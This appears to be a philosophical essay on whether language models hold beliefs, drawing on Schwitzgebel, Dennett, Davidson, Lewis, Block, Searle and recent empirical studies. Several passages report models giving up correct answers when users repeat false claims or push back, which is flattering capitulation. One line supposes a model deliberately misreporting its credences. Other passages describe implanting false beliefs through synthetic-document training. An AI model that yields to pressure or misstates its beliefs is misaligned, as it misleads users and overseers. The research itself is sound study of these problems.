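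But nobody could learn such a profile as a list. To tell whether a new behaviour belongs to it, we have to work out what it would make sense to do if the dungarees were hideous, given what the person wants. Anyone who accepts this concedes much of Moore and Botterill's case, since they hold that a belief's content comes first and that behaviour follows from its interaction with other states.

### Belief with an asterisk

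There is no agreed way to tell whether a machine feels surprise, so the experiential part of the profile is hard to apply to machines. Schwitzgebel therefore defines *belief\** in terms of having the right behavioural dispositions, and the right cognitive dispositions that can be explained in terms of behaviour, without making any commitment about experience.

One of his examples is a nurse's assistant robot. Someone moves the pills from their usual drawer while the robot is away, and when it is time to give them out, the robot goes to that drawer. If it is sophisticated enough, it will also tell people that the pills are there, and when it finds the drawer empty, it will ask whether somebody moved them or start a search instead of holding out an empty hand to the patient. It is then natural to explain its behaviour by saying that it believed\* the pills were in the drawer.

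A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets conditions such as these:

- It consistently says so when someone asks directly.
- It often says so, or says things that fit, when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it.
- It combines the fact with its other beliefs\* to reach conclusions that matter to what it writes next.
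- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against the fact.

Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 met these conditions for widely known facts such as this one, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He expected models to change quickly. He proposed no sharp boundary, and required only that an ascription of belief\* be good enough for the purpose at hand.

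### From the profile to tests

Researchers can turn these conditions into tests. Suppose they want to know whether a model believes\* that cakes usually bake at 350°F.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Reword the question | Ask how hot the oven should be for a sponge |
| Use the fact as a premise | Ask which burns a bakery's safety rules should cover, without mentioning the temperature |
| Contradict the model | Say that professional bakers use 450°F |
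| Change the task | Ask for the software for a smart oven |

Repeating a question is a weaker test than any of these. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

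The researchers suspected that the model had memorised some of the answers in isolation. For each fact in a larger set, they asked about eight or so related facts, then multiplied the model's share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of its shares for the related ones. If it always got the main question right, and got two related questions right 100% and 25% of the time, the score would be 1 × √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5. They looked only at questions that Qwen3 always answered correctly. When simulated peers pressed it, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points for the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. Knowing related facts seems to make the model less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. However, a person might also give way if several colleagues agreed on a different name for an obscure official, and that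 could be reasonable.

### Choices that nobody made

Answers can also change without any pressure. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of Twenty Questions. A model had to secretly pick one item from a list of ten numbers or ten named things, then answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked the model what it had picked in a copy of the conversation, so that the question didn't affect the game.

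| Model, without extended reasoning | Changes per turn, numbers | Changes per turn, named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Almost every game included at least one change, but the researchers' automated judge found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers. The model's opponent would therefore have noticed nothing wrong.

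The models kept to their choice only when it was written in the context. They probably never made a hidden choice, and each time someone asked, they produced an answer that fit the conversation so far. If so, they had no belief\* about what they had picked. This is little evidence about beliefs\* on matters such as the capital of France, which the models could have learned in training.

### Repeated false claims

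*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. They tested seven older models on 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", repeating each one 50 times in a single conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. The other four models stayed below 1.5%. ChatGPT 3.5 accepted 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 by the fiftieth, and in some conversations it alternated between agreeing and disagreeing.

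More recent models still give in to objections in some tests. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about climate change, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three gave in.

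*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tries to predict which beliefs will move. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. The stability of a belief P is:

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

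Here x ranges over the other statements in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve, and t is a threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements, and Pr(P | x) is above t for 150 of them, the stability of P is 0.75. The researchers estimated Pr(P | x) by applying a probe to the model's activations for the sentence "Given x, P", so the measure isn't purely behavioural. Across 12 models, the median of the average scores was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

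They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times about each. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's original answer changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. But the differences were small, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only 12 combinations, including one where the probability changed more for the more stable beliefs. High stability isn't always good, because a model that never gives up a false belief is also stable.

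### Implanting a belief

Researchers can try to give a model a false belief and then test how many of the dispositions that make up that belief it acquires. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false claims, including that cakes bake at 450°F. They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B: putting the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights that seemed to store the true fact, and training the model on synthetic documents. The training data contained 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other synthetic documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

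Editing the weights worked poorly on all the tests. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use most of the false claims in new tasks, such as writing recipes or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Only the beliefs from documents usually survived both when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and when a second model argued against the beliefs for four turns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly reports that training models to adopt whatever facts a prompt supplies worked better than prompting alone, but that the resulting beliefs were still too weak to resist sustained push-back.

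*Layer of Truth* (2025) found that repeating plausible falsehoods during further training could abruptly flip a model's beliefs. The changes also spread to other prompts, tasks and languages.

Slocum and colleagues had less success with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Like Ellen, it followed one rule in some settings and another elsewhere, so a dispositionalist would probably call this in-between belief. The scoring may have missed milder cases, because the researchers left out responses that didn't clearly favour either the true or the false claim.

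### Excuses, and training to the test

If the researchers had given the model only physics problems, they would have concluded that it believed the inverse cube law. A belief's profile includes an unlimited number of dispositions, and any set of tests samples only some of them. We also judge people's beliefs from small samples, but people who match part of a stereotype usually match the rest, and we have long experience of the exceptions. For models, researchers have to establish how well one answer predicts others, and a new training method may change that.

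It is also unclear what "other things being equal" means for a language model. We know roughly what excuses Joe, such as his stinginess. If a model agrees with a user who is wrong, its training to be agreeable could be a similar excuse, or it could be evidence that the model had no firm belief. Instructions to play a character raise the same problem. It also affected the scoring in Rodriguez's study. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that nobody could interpret reliably.

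One possible test is whether the lapse is confined to the conversation where it occurred. Rodriguez and colleagues showed models their own false answers in a new conversation, and four of the seven models corrected every one. By this standard, their lapses look excused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made only four errors but corrected none of them, so it may have lacked the true belief on those points. However, this test treats a new conversation as the model's normal condition, and someone who uses a model for hours at a time could reasonably disagree.

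Training can also improve the answers that researchers test without changing the rest of the profile. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep giving the same answer about which number it had picked. Afterward, the model changed its answer on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but the judge still found contradictions in every game. To detect this, researchers need tests that differ from the training. Slocum and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because their test, writing software for an oven, is very different from the documents that taught the model the wrong temperature.

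## Belief as what best explains behaviour

Suppose a model trained on false documents about cakes repeats their claims and also writes oven software with the wrong temperature. It is natural to explain both behaviours by saying that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is just to behave in ways that can be explained like this.

### The intentional stance

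Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. An engineer who takes the physical stance towards the nursing robot calculates its movements from its voltages, motors and mass. From the design stance, she assumes that it works as its builders intended, and predicts that its timer will go off at eight o'clock and its program will read the line "pills: drawer". From the intentional stance, she ignores both the physics and the program, and predicts that the robot will go to the drawer because it wants to give the patient his pills and believes they are there.

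In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett described how the intentional stance works. The observer decides to treat the system as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

We can ascribe beliefs and desires to anything. In Dennett's example, a lectern could be described as wanting to be at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. That would explain why it doesn't move, but we already knew that it wouldn't. The intentional stance is worth taking towards the robot because it gives predictions that would otherwise require reading the code.

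Dennett denied that this makes beliefs fictions. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. Watching a stockbroker order shares by telephone, they foresee every movement of his fingers. But they miss a real pattern unless they see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. We capture that pattern when we describe him as wanting the shares.

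### Radical interpretation and charity

A single action always has more than one explanation. A robot that goes to the drawer may want the pills and believe they are there, or it may want to avoid the pills and believe they are in the cabinet. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, stress that on this view an observer therefore has to ascribe beliefs and desires together.

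Davidson and Lewis asked how someone could do this for a stranger whose language and opinions are both unknown, a task they called radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter can tell which sentences the stranger holds true and in what circumstances. Suppose the stranger, Kurt, holds "Es regnet" true mostly when it is raining near him. Whether he holds it true depends on what the sentence means and on what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter knows neither. The principle of charity lets her assume that he is usually right about the weather, so the sentence probably means that it is raining. If Kurt says "Es regnet" on a dry day, she can explain it as a mistake, perhaps because he heard a garden sprinkler. If her interpretation makes most of his statements false, she has probably misread his language.

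Lewis's interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and looks for the beliefs, desires and meanings that fit them best. Lewis's version of charity says that Karl should believe what he ought to believe given his evidence and upbringing, even if it is false. The interpreter therefore correctly concludes that the patient who slept while a nurse moved his pills thinks they are still in the cabinet, because he last saw them there. An interpreter who simply maximised true beliefs would conclude that he thinks they are in the drawer. Lewis also required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, which rules out most of the stranger explanations of why someone opens a drawer.

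Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, note that for Davidson and Lewis, having a mind means being interpretable against a background of rationality and truth. For Dennett, ascribing mental states is justified if doing so predicts behaviour well enough. Most recent work on language models tests prediction, so it is closer to Dennett's view.

### The argument that language models have beliefs

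Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend an interpretationist account of language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). With a premise about action that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, the argument runs:

1. A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.
2. Language models perform actions.
3. The hypothesis that they are rational and have certain beliefs and desires predicts those actions well enough.
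4. So language models have those beliefs and desires.

The first premise is interpretationism. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that the view ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems.

The second may seem doubtful because a language model by itself only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can pick out a bag of crisps from a counter on request. They also see no reason why a person whose whole life took place in text could not have beliefs. In a game about dividing money, an early version of ChatGPT offered its partner more if it had already played the partner's role. Coding agents provide better evidence, because they break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. If a test fails because a file is missing, we can predict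 that an agent that notices this and wants the program to work will create the file.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. An agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Neither seems decisive, since a temporary worker also takes her goals from a manager, people with severe amnesia have beliefs, and an agent can keep notes in a file, as the nursing robot does. Goldstein and Levinstein are more concerned that training and instructions may produce competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires, which would count against the third premise.

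In support of that premise, Goldstein and Lederman propose that a model in a given conversation wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever the prompt tells it to pursue. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Goldstein and Lederman value this description because it is manageable and often predicts accurately. Suppose a user asks a model to plan a child's birthday party. An observer who knows nothing about the model's weights can predict that it will suggest games and a cake, and warn about nuts if the user mentions a nut allergy.

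### Unstable behaviour

The main objection to the third premise is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, so its behaviour may not serve any unified set of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the reasoning to that of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers.

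They add that a failure counts against an ability only if the lack of that ability is the best explanation. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", probably because the software may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" before the network processes it. This is more a problem with how the model receives the word than with its ability to count. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many give a number, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

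Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two other replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent. The agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, and a new conversation about poetry involves a different agent. This helps only up to a point, since anything looks consistent if we divide it finely enough. A believer that lasted for one sentence could never contradict itself, but ascribing beliefs to it would predict nothing about the next sentence. The second reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing answers, and that models often say things they don't believe. If so, their answers are poorer evidence of what they believe, and an observer has to find other evidence.

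Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the case for belief is suggestive but not settled, and call for research on how stable a model's behaviour is across prompts.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Block attacked the first premise in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and prints its second line. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them. It repeats this until the hour ends.

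The machine's answers are as sensible as those the programmers thought of, so an observer who treated it as a rational agent would predict its behaviour very well. By the first premise, it has beliefs. Yet it only matches strings of text, and Block thought it obvious that such a machine has no intelligence. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

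Nobody could build this machine. If the judge has only 100 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 50 turns, the machine needs answers for 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different sequences, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, then, anything that converses this well is not looking up its answers. But the first premise is a claim about what belief is, so Block's example only has to be possible in principle.

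A more promising reply is that the beliefs belong to the programmers, who decided in advance what the machine would say in every situation. The machine replays their decisions, much as a remote-controlled robot carries out its operator's. This seems right, but it depends on where the machine's answers come from, which the first premise leaves out. An interpretationist can add a condition that excludes stored answers. The account is then no longer purely about behaviour, but that seems a minor concession.

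Language models are not machines of this sort. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that researchers trained on arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock. It first memorised its training examples and got most new ones wrong. With more training, it learned a general method and lost the memorised answers. Another network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left out every game that began with one of these, but the network played those games just as well. Such results remove Block's reason for denying that a model has beliefs, but they don't show that a model's behaviour is orderly enough to satisfy the third premise.

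### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested this for degrees of belief. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- *Kidney disease.* Given a patient's age, blood pressure history and other details from a US health survey, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- *Werewolf.* Given the transcript of a party game in which some players have secret roles, is a particular player a werewolf?
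- *Social science.* Given a description of an experiment, which of two conditions produced the higher average result?

For every case, each model answered sixteen questions. Those about kidney disease were:

| Kind of question | How many | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | State the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Rating or range | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
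| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient have a screening test? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | Missing a case is twice as costly as screening someone healthy |

The last three examples describe the same decision in different words. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 that the patient has the disease.

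- *Threshold:* 0.4 is above 0.333, so it should screen.
- *Bet:* The expected gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, so it should accept.
- *Error costs:* The expected cost of not screening is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the expected cost of screening is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so it should screen.

With a credence of 0.3, the bet would lose 0.1 points on average, the two costs would be 0.6 and 0.7, and the answer would be no each time. In general, a bet that pays r points for each point risked is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). The researchers used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

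They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers about one case. For each yes-or-no question j, the probability of a yes depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case in a domain, and βⱼ is positive, so a higher z makes a yes more likely. A yes is more likely than a no when z is high enough to make the right-hand side positive.

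Suppose that this point is 1/3. If βⱼ is 5, raising z from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the probability of a yes from 0.03 to 0.81, so the model nearly follows a rule. If βⱼ is 1, the same change raises it only from 0.33 to 0.57, so knowing z helps little in predicting the answer.

The probability that the model states follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve between 0 and 1:

Pr(aⱼ | z) = Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

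The average of this distribution is z, so z is on the same scale as the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities vary less when φ is larger. If z is 0.4 and φ is 23, they average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

These restrictions matter because one number can encode anything if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. Its first decimal place could hold the answer to one question, its second the answer to another, and so on. Such a number would predict all sixteen answers but would not be a degree of belief.

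### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder used about 80% of the cases to fit the equations and to decide when to stop fitting. For each remaining case, they estimated z from the probability, the rating and the range, and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability, the rating and the range.

They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

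In a harder test, the researchers fitted the equations to two of the three wordings of the decisions and predicted the answers to the third. They did the same with the three domains. Predictions remained accurate for the best models but became much worse for weaker ones. This is better evidence for belief than the main test, because an observer who understands what somebody believes should be able to predict new kinds of choices.

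For the best models, a single stated probability predicted behaviour nearly as well as all the other answers together, with over 90% of their predictive success above chance. If the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. It predicted the behaviour of weaker models much less well.

The weaker models also showed framing effects, meaning their decisions depended on which of the equivalent wordings they saw. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same decision under another wording. For example, a model might screen a patient when told to do so above 33%, but decline a bet on the same patient at two to one. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model the researchers examined closely.

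A model can show a framing effect and still have a belief. A person who avoids gambling might make the same two choices. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the answers of weaker models can reflect one underlying degree of belief, which the models convert into a decision differently for each wording. Distinguishing the belief from the decision is useful because two answers can conflict and still both rise and fall with the same degree of belief. But the looser the connection between that degree of belief and the answers, the less it explains them.

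### When statements and decisions come apart

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Khurram Yamin, Wilder and colleagues, tests stated probabilities more strictly. The researchers gave four models patient cases from four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

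If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill is its real credence, it should reflect all the information about the illness that the model's diagnosis reflects. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, but diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the other 80, the diagnoses used information that the stated probabilities left out. This test requires no assumption about the model's preferences. A very cautious doctor and a reckless one would both pass if they reported their credences honestly.

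All sixteen combinations of model and task failed, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The largest discrepancies were in the heart disease task.

The researchers also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and task, and clearly failed to only for Llama on the fever task. So the stated probabilities helped predict what most of the models would do, even where those probabilities left information out.

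Passing both tests would show only that a rational agent with the stated credences could have behaved the same way. A sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its credences.

### What successful prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Suppose a short program calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, then compares that risk with the threshold in each question. One number would predict its decisions perfectly. An interpretationist could reply that the program has a few very limited beliefs, like McCarthy's thermostat, and that it couldn't play Werewolf. But if so, success within one domain is weak evidence for richer beliefs, and the argument for them depends mostly on the predictions across domains.

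Most of the decision questions also included a goal for the model to pursue. The experiment therefore tests whether a model acts on a degree of belief when it is given a goal. It provides much less evidence about whether the model has desires of its own, which Goldstein and Levinstein's account requires.

Every prompt also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A capable model can estimate a probability there and compare it with the threshold. Its sixteen answers would be consistent if it reached a similar estimate each time, even if it had no estimate before it was asked. This is no problem for an interpretationist, but a representationalist would want to know whether the number describes a stored state or a reliable way of producing an estimate.

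In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) avoids part of this dispute by using the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something with the belief, whether or not this is enough for actual belief. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs. That is true, but researchers can study what quasi-beliefs predict in the meantime.

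### The weights, the conversation or the character

Suppose a hospital runs one language model in forty conversations at once. In one, a nurse tells it that the pills are in the drawer, and in another, a different nurse tells it that they are in the kitchen. Both conversations use the same weights, so if the believer is the model as a whole, it seems to believe both claims.

Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation may move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, while each server handles many conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, where the shopper deals with a single cart that computers around the world maintain together.

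This suggests that the believer is a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers a slightly different candidate, the thread, because some services switch models during a conversation. The thread continues through the switch, while one virtual instance ends and another begins.

Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance by looking inside the network. As a model processes a conversation, it stores some of the numbers it computes for each token and uses them to process later tokens. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Its activations represented "rabbit" before it had written the first word, and this helped steer the line towards that ending. If another model took over halfway through, it could not use the stored numbers. It would have to process the transcript again with its own weights,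 and might aim for "habit" instead.

A switch would probably matter less for beliefs than this suggests. The transcript would still contain the nurse's statement that the pills are in the drawer, and the new model would act on it. But anything the first model had inferred and not written down could be lost.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the connection between one step of a conversation and the next is too weak for there to be a lasting believer, because only the transcript and the weights link them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more than text passes between steps. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a conversation, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. But they add that a new server running the same model can rebuild these numbers almost exactly from the transcript, so Birch could say that the transcript and the weights are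 enough to link the steps. The better reply is that a belief can last even if the system has to reconstruct it each time, as long as it does so reliably.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas, which are stable characters with their own values and traits. A model's usual persona is the helpful assistant. Another, which Chalmers calls "Aura" and several people have described to him, claims to be conscious. Researchers pushed a model towards this persona over a long conversation and tracked the change in its activations. They were able to prevent the behaviour by keeping the activations close to those of the assistant.

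Suppose that the assistant gradually turns into Aura in one conversation, and that Aura is present throughout another. The three views count the believers differently:

| View | What holds the beliefs | Believers in the two conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | The model running in one conversation | Two, one in each |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | Three: the assistant, and an Aura in each conversation |
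| Model-persona | The mechanisms in the model that produce one persona, wherever it appears | Two: the assistant and Aura |

Taking personas into account can improve predictions. Someone who assumes that a model wants to be helpful, honest and harmless will not foresee what Aura says about itself. But a model that has become Aura can still use everything it learned as the assistant. If a nurse mentioned the drawer at the start, Aura will presumably give the right answer about the pills, so there is little reason to attribute that belief to a new believer. Beckmann and Butlin compare the change to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people regard him as the same man before and after the accident.

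The model-persona view has the opposite difficulty. It treats Aura as a single believer, so if two users told Aura contradictory things in separate conversations, it could believe both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But knowing that Aura believes both isn't much use for predicting what it will do next, because that depends on which conversation it is in.

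Both persona views work best if personas have clear boundaries, but evidence that they do is still limited. Not every role a model plays counts as a persona. Beckmann and Butlin treat a model's portrayal of Charles Darwin as a shallower performance, because playing such roles mostly left the model's representation of truth unchanged.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a degree of belief depends on the particular conversation. They took 30 cases from each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without having to give a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. About half of the variance in the answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences between answers that continued the same piece.

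In a related test, they predicted a model's answers from other answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning were still fairly good predictors, presumably because the weights were the same, but those that followed the same reasoning were generally better, sometimes by a lot. Whether we should ascribe a belief to the model or to a particular conversation may therefore depend on the belief. We can ascribe the belief that Paris is in France to the model in general, since its behaviour in nearly every conversation will fit that belief. A belief about where one patient's pills are belongs to the conversation in which somebody mentioned them, and a degree of belief about a difficult diagnosis belongs partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

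This may also explain some of the failures in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that the first answer could not influence the second. If the model reasoned differently in each, it could have reported its credence honestly in one and acted on a slightly different credence in the other. The decision would then contain information that the stated probability lacked, even though the model had not misreported anything.

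## What the formal versions leave out: meaning, truth and experience

Saying that a language model believes Paris is in France assumes that something in the model is about Paris. Formal accounts of belief similarly assume that their symbols are about something. An engineer who builds a Bayesian network decides that the variable D means the pills are in the drawer, and the arithmetic would work equally well if D meant that it was raining in Peru. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why a false belief is faulty, or show whether a believer must be capable of experience.

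### The Chinese room

In 1980, Searle wrote about programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A program that answers that the man didn't eat the hamburger seems to understand the story and to believe something about him.

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a story in Chinese, some questions about it in Chinese, and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to which others, going only by their shapes. To people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's. His argument runs as follows:

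1. *Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.* One could object that a better program would simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replies that he could run that program too, by opening and closing valves in water pipes laid out like the brain's connections.
2. *Searle doesn't understand the story.* Understanding comes in degrees, so one could say that he understands a little. He replies that he understands some German, but no Chinese at all.
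3. *Nothing else in the room understands it either.* The "systems reply" is that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rules and his scrap paper, and that the whole system understands.
4. *So running a program is not enough for understanding.*

Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that he memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. But this assumes that a person understands whatever any system inside him understands. If memorising the rules created a second system in his head, with little connection to the one that speaks English, he might be unable to report what it knew. Searle objects that the only evidence for this second system is its good answers, and that the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He is right that they don't prove understanding,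 but his own ignorance of Chinese doesn't disprove it, since the parts of a brain don't understand anything by themselves.

Searle thought that some machines can think, because he regarded people as machines. In his view, understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, and science has to find out what else has them. His argument therefore provides no way to test whether a particular computer has these powers.

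Another reply is to accept the conclusion but have the program control a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answers that the camera would only send him more symbols, and that some of the symbols he passed out would move the arms without his knowing. But a symbol's connection to hamburgers may depend on its causal history rather than on what the person handling it knows.

### How a word could be about Paris

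A model trained only on text cannot perceive the world. Millière and Buckner compare it to someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the grounding problem in 1990. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020.

*To learn what a word means, a system needs some connection to what the word stands for.* Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machines exist. They argue that its meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. This account works less well for "Paris", because the same pattern of relations can fit very different things. For example, the rules for the word "and" also describe an electrical circuit that turns on only when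 both inputs are on.

Many current models process images as well as text, so the objection that a model has no connection to the things its words refer to no longer applies to them. Externalists, who hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, reject the objection even for models trained only on text. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers that goes back to when the person received the name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this to language models with an example. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong. The name "Paris" in a model's training text has the same kind of history, since people who had been to the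 city wrote some of that text.

### Whether meaning needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept much of this externalism but think it leaves out the speaker's intentions. They argue:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
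3. So their outputs are meaningless.

To support the claim that meaning requires intentions, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that her statement is false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, so what she meant seems to determine what she said. The intention need not be a conscious thought, as it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to use the word.

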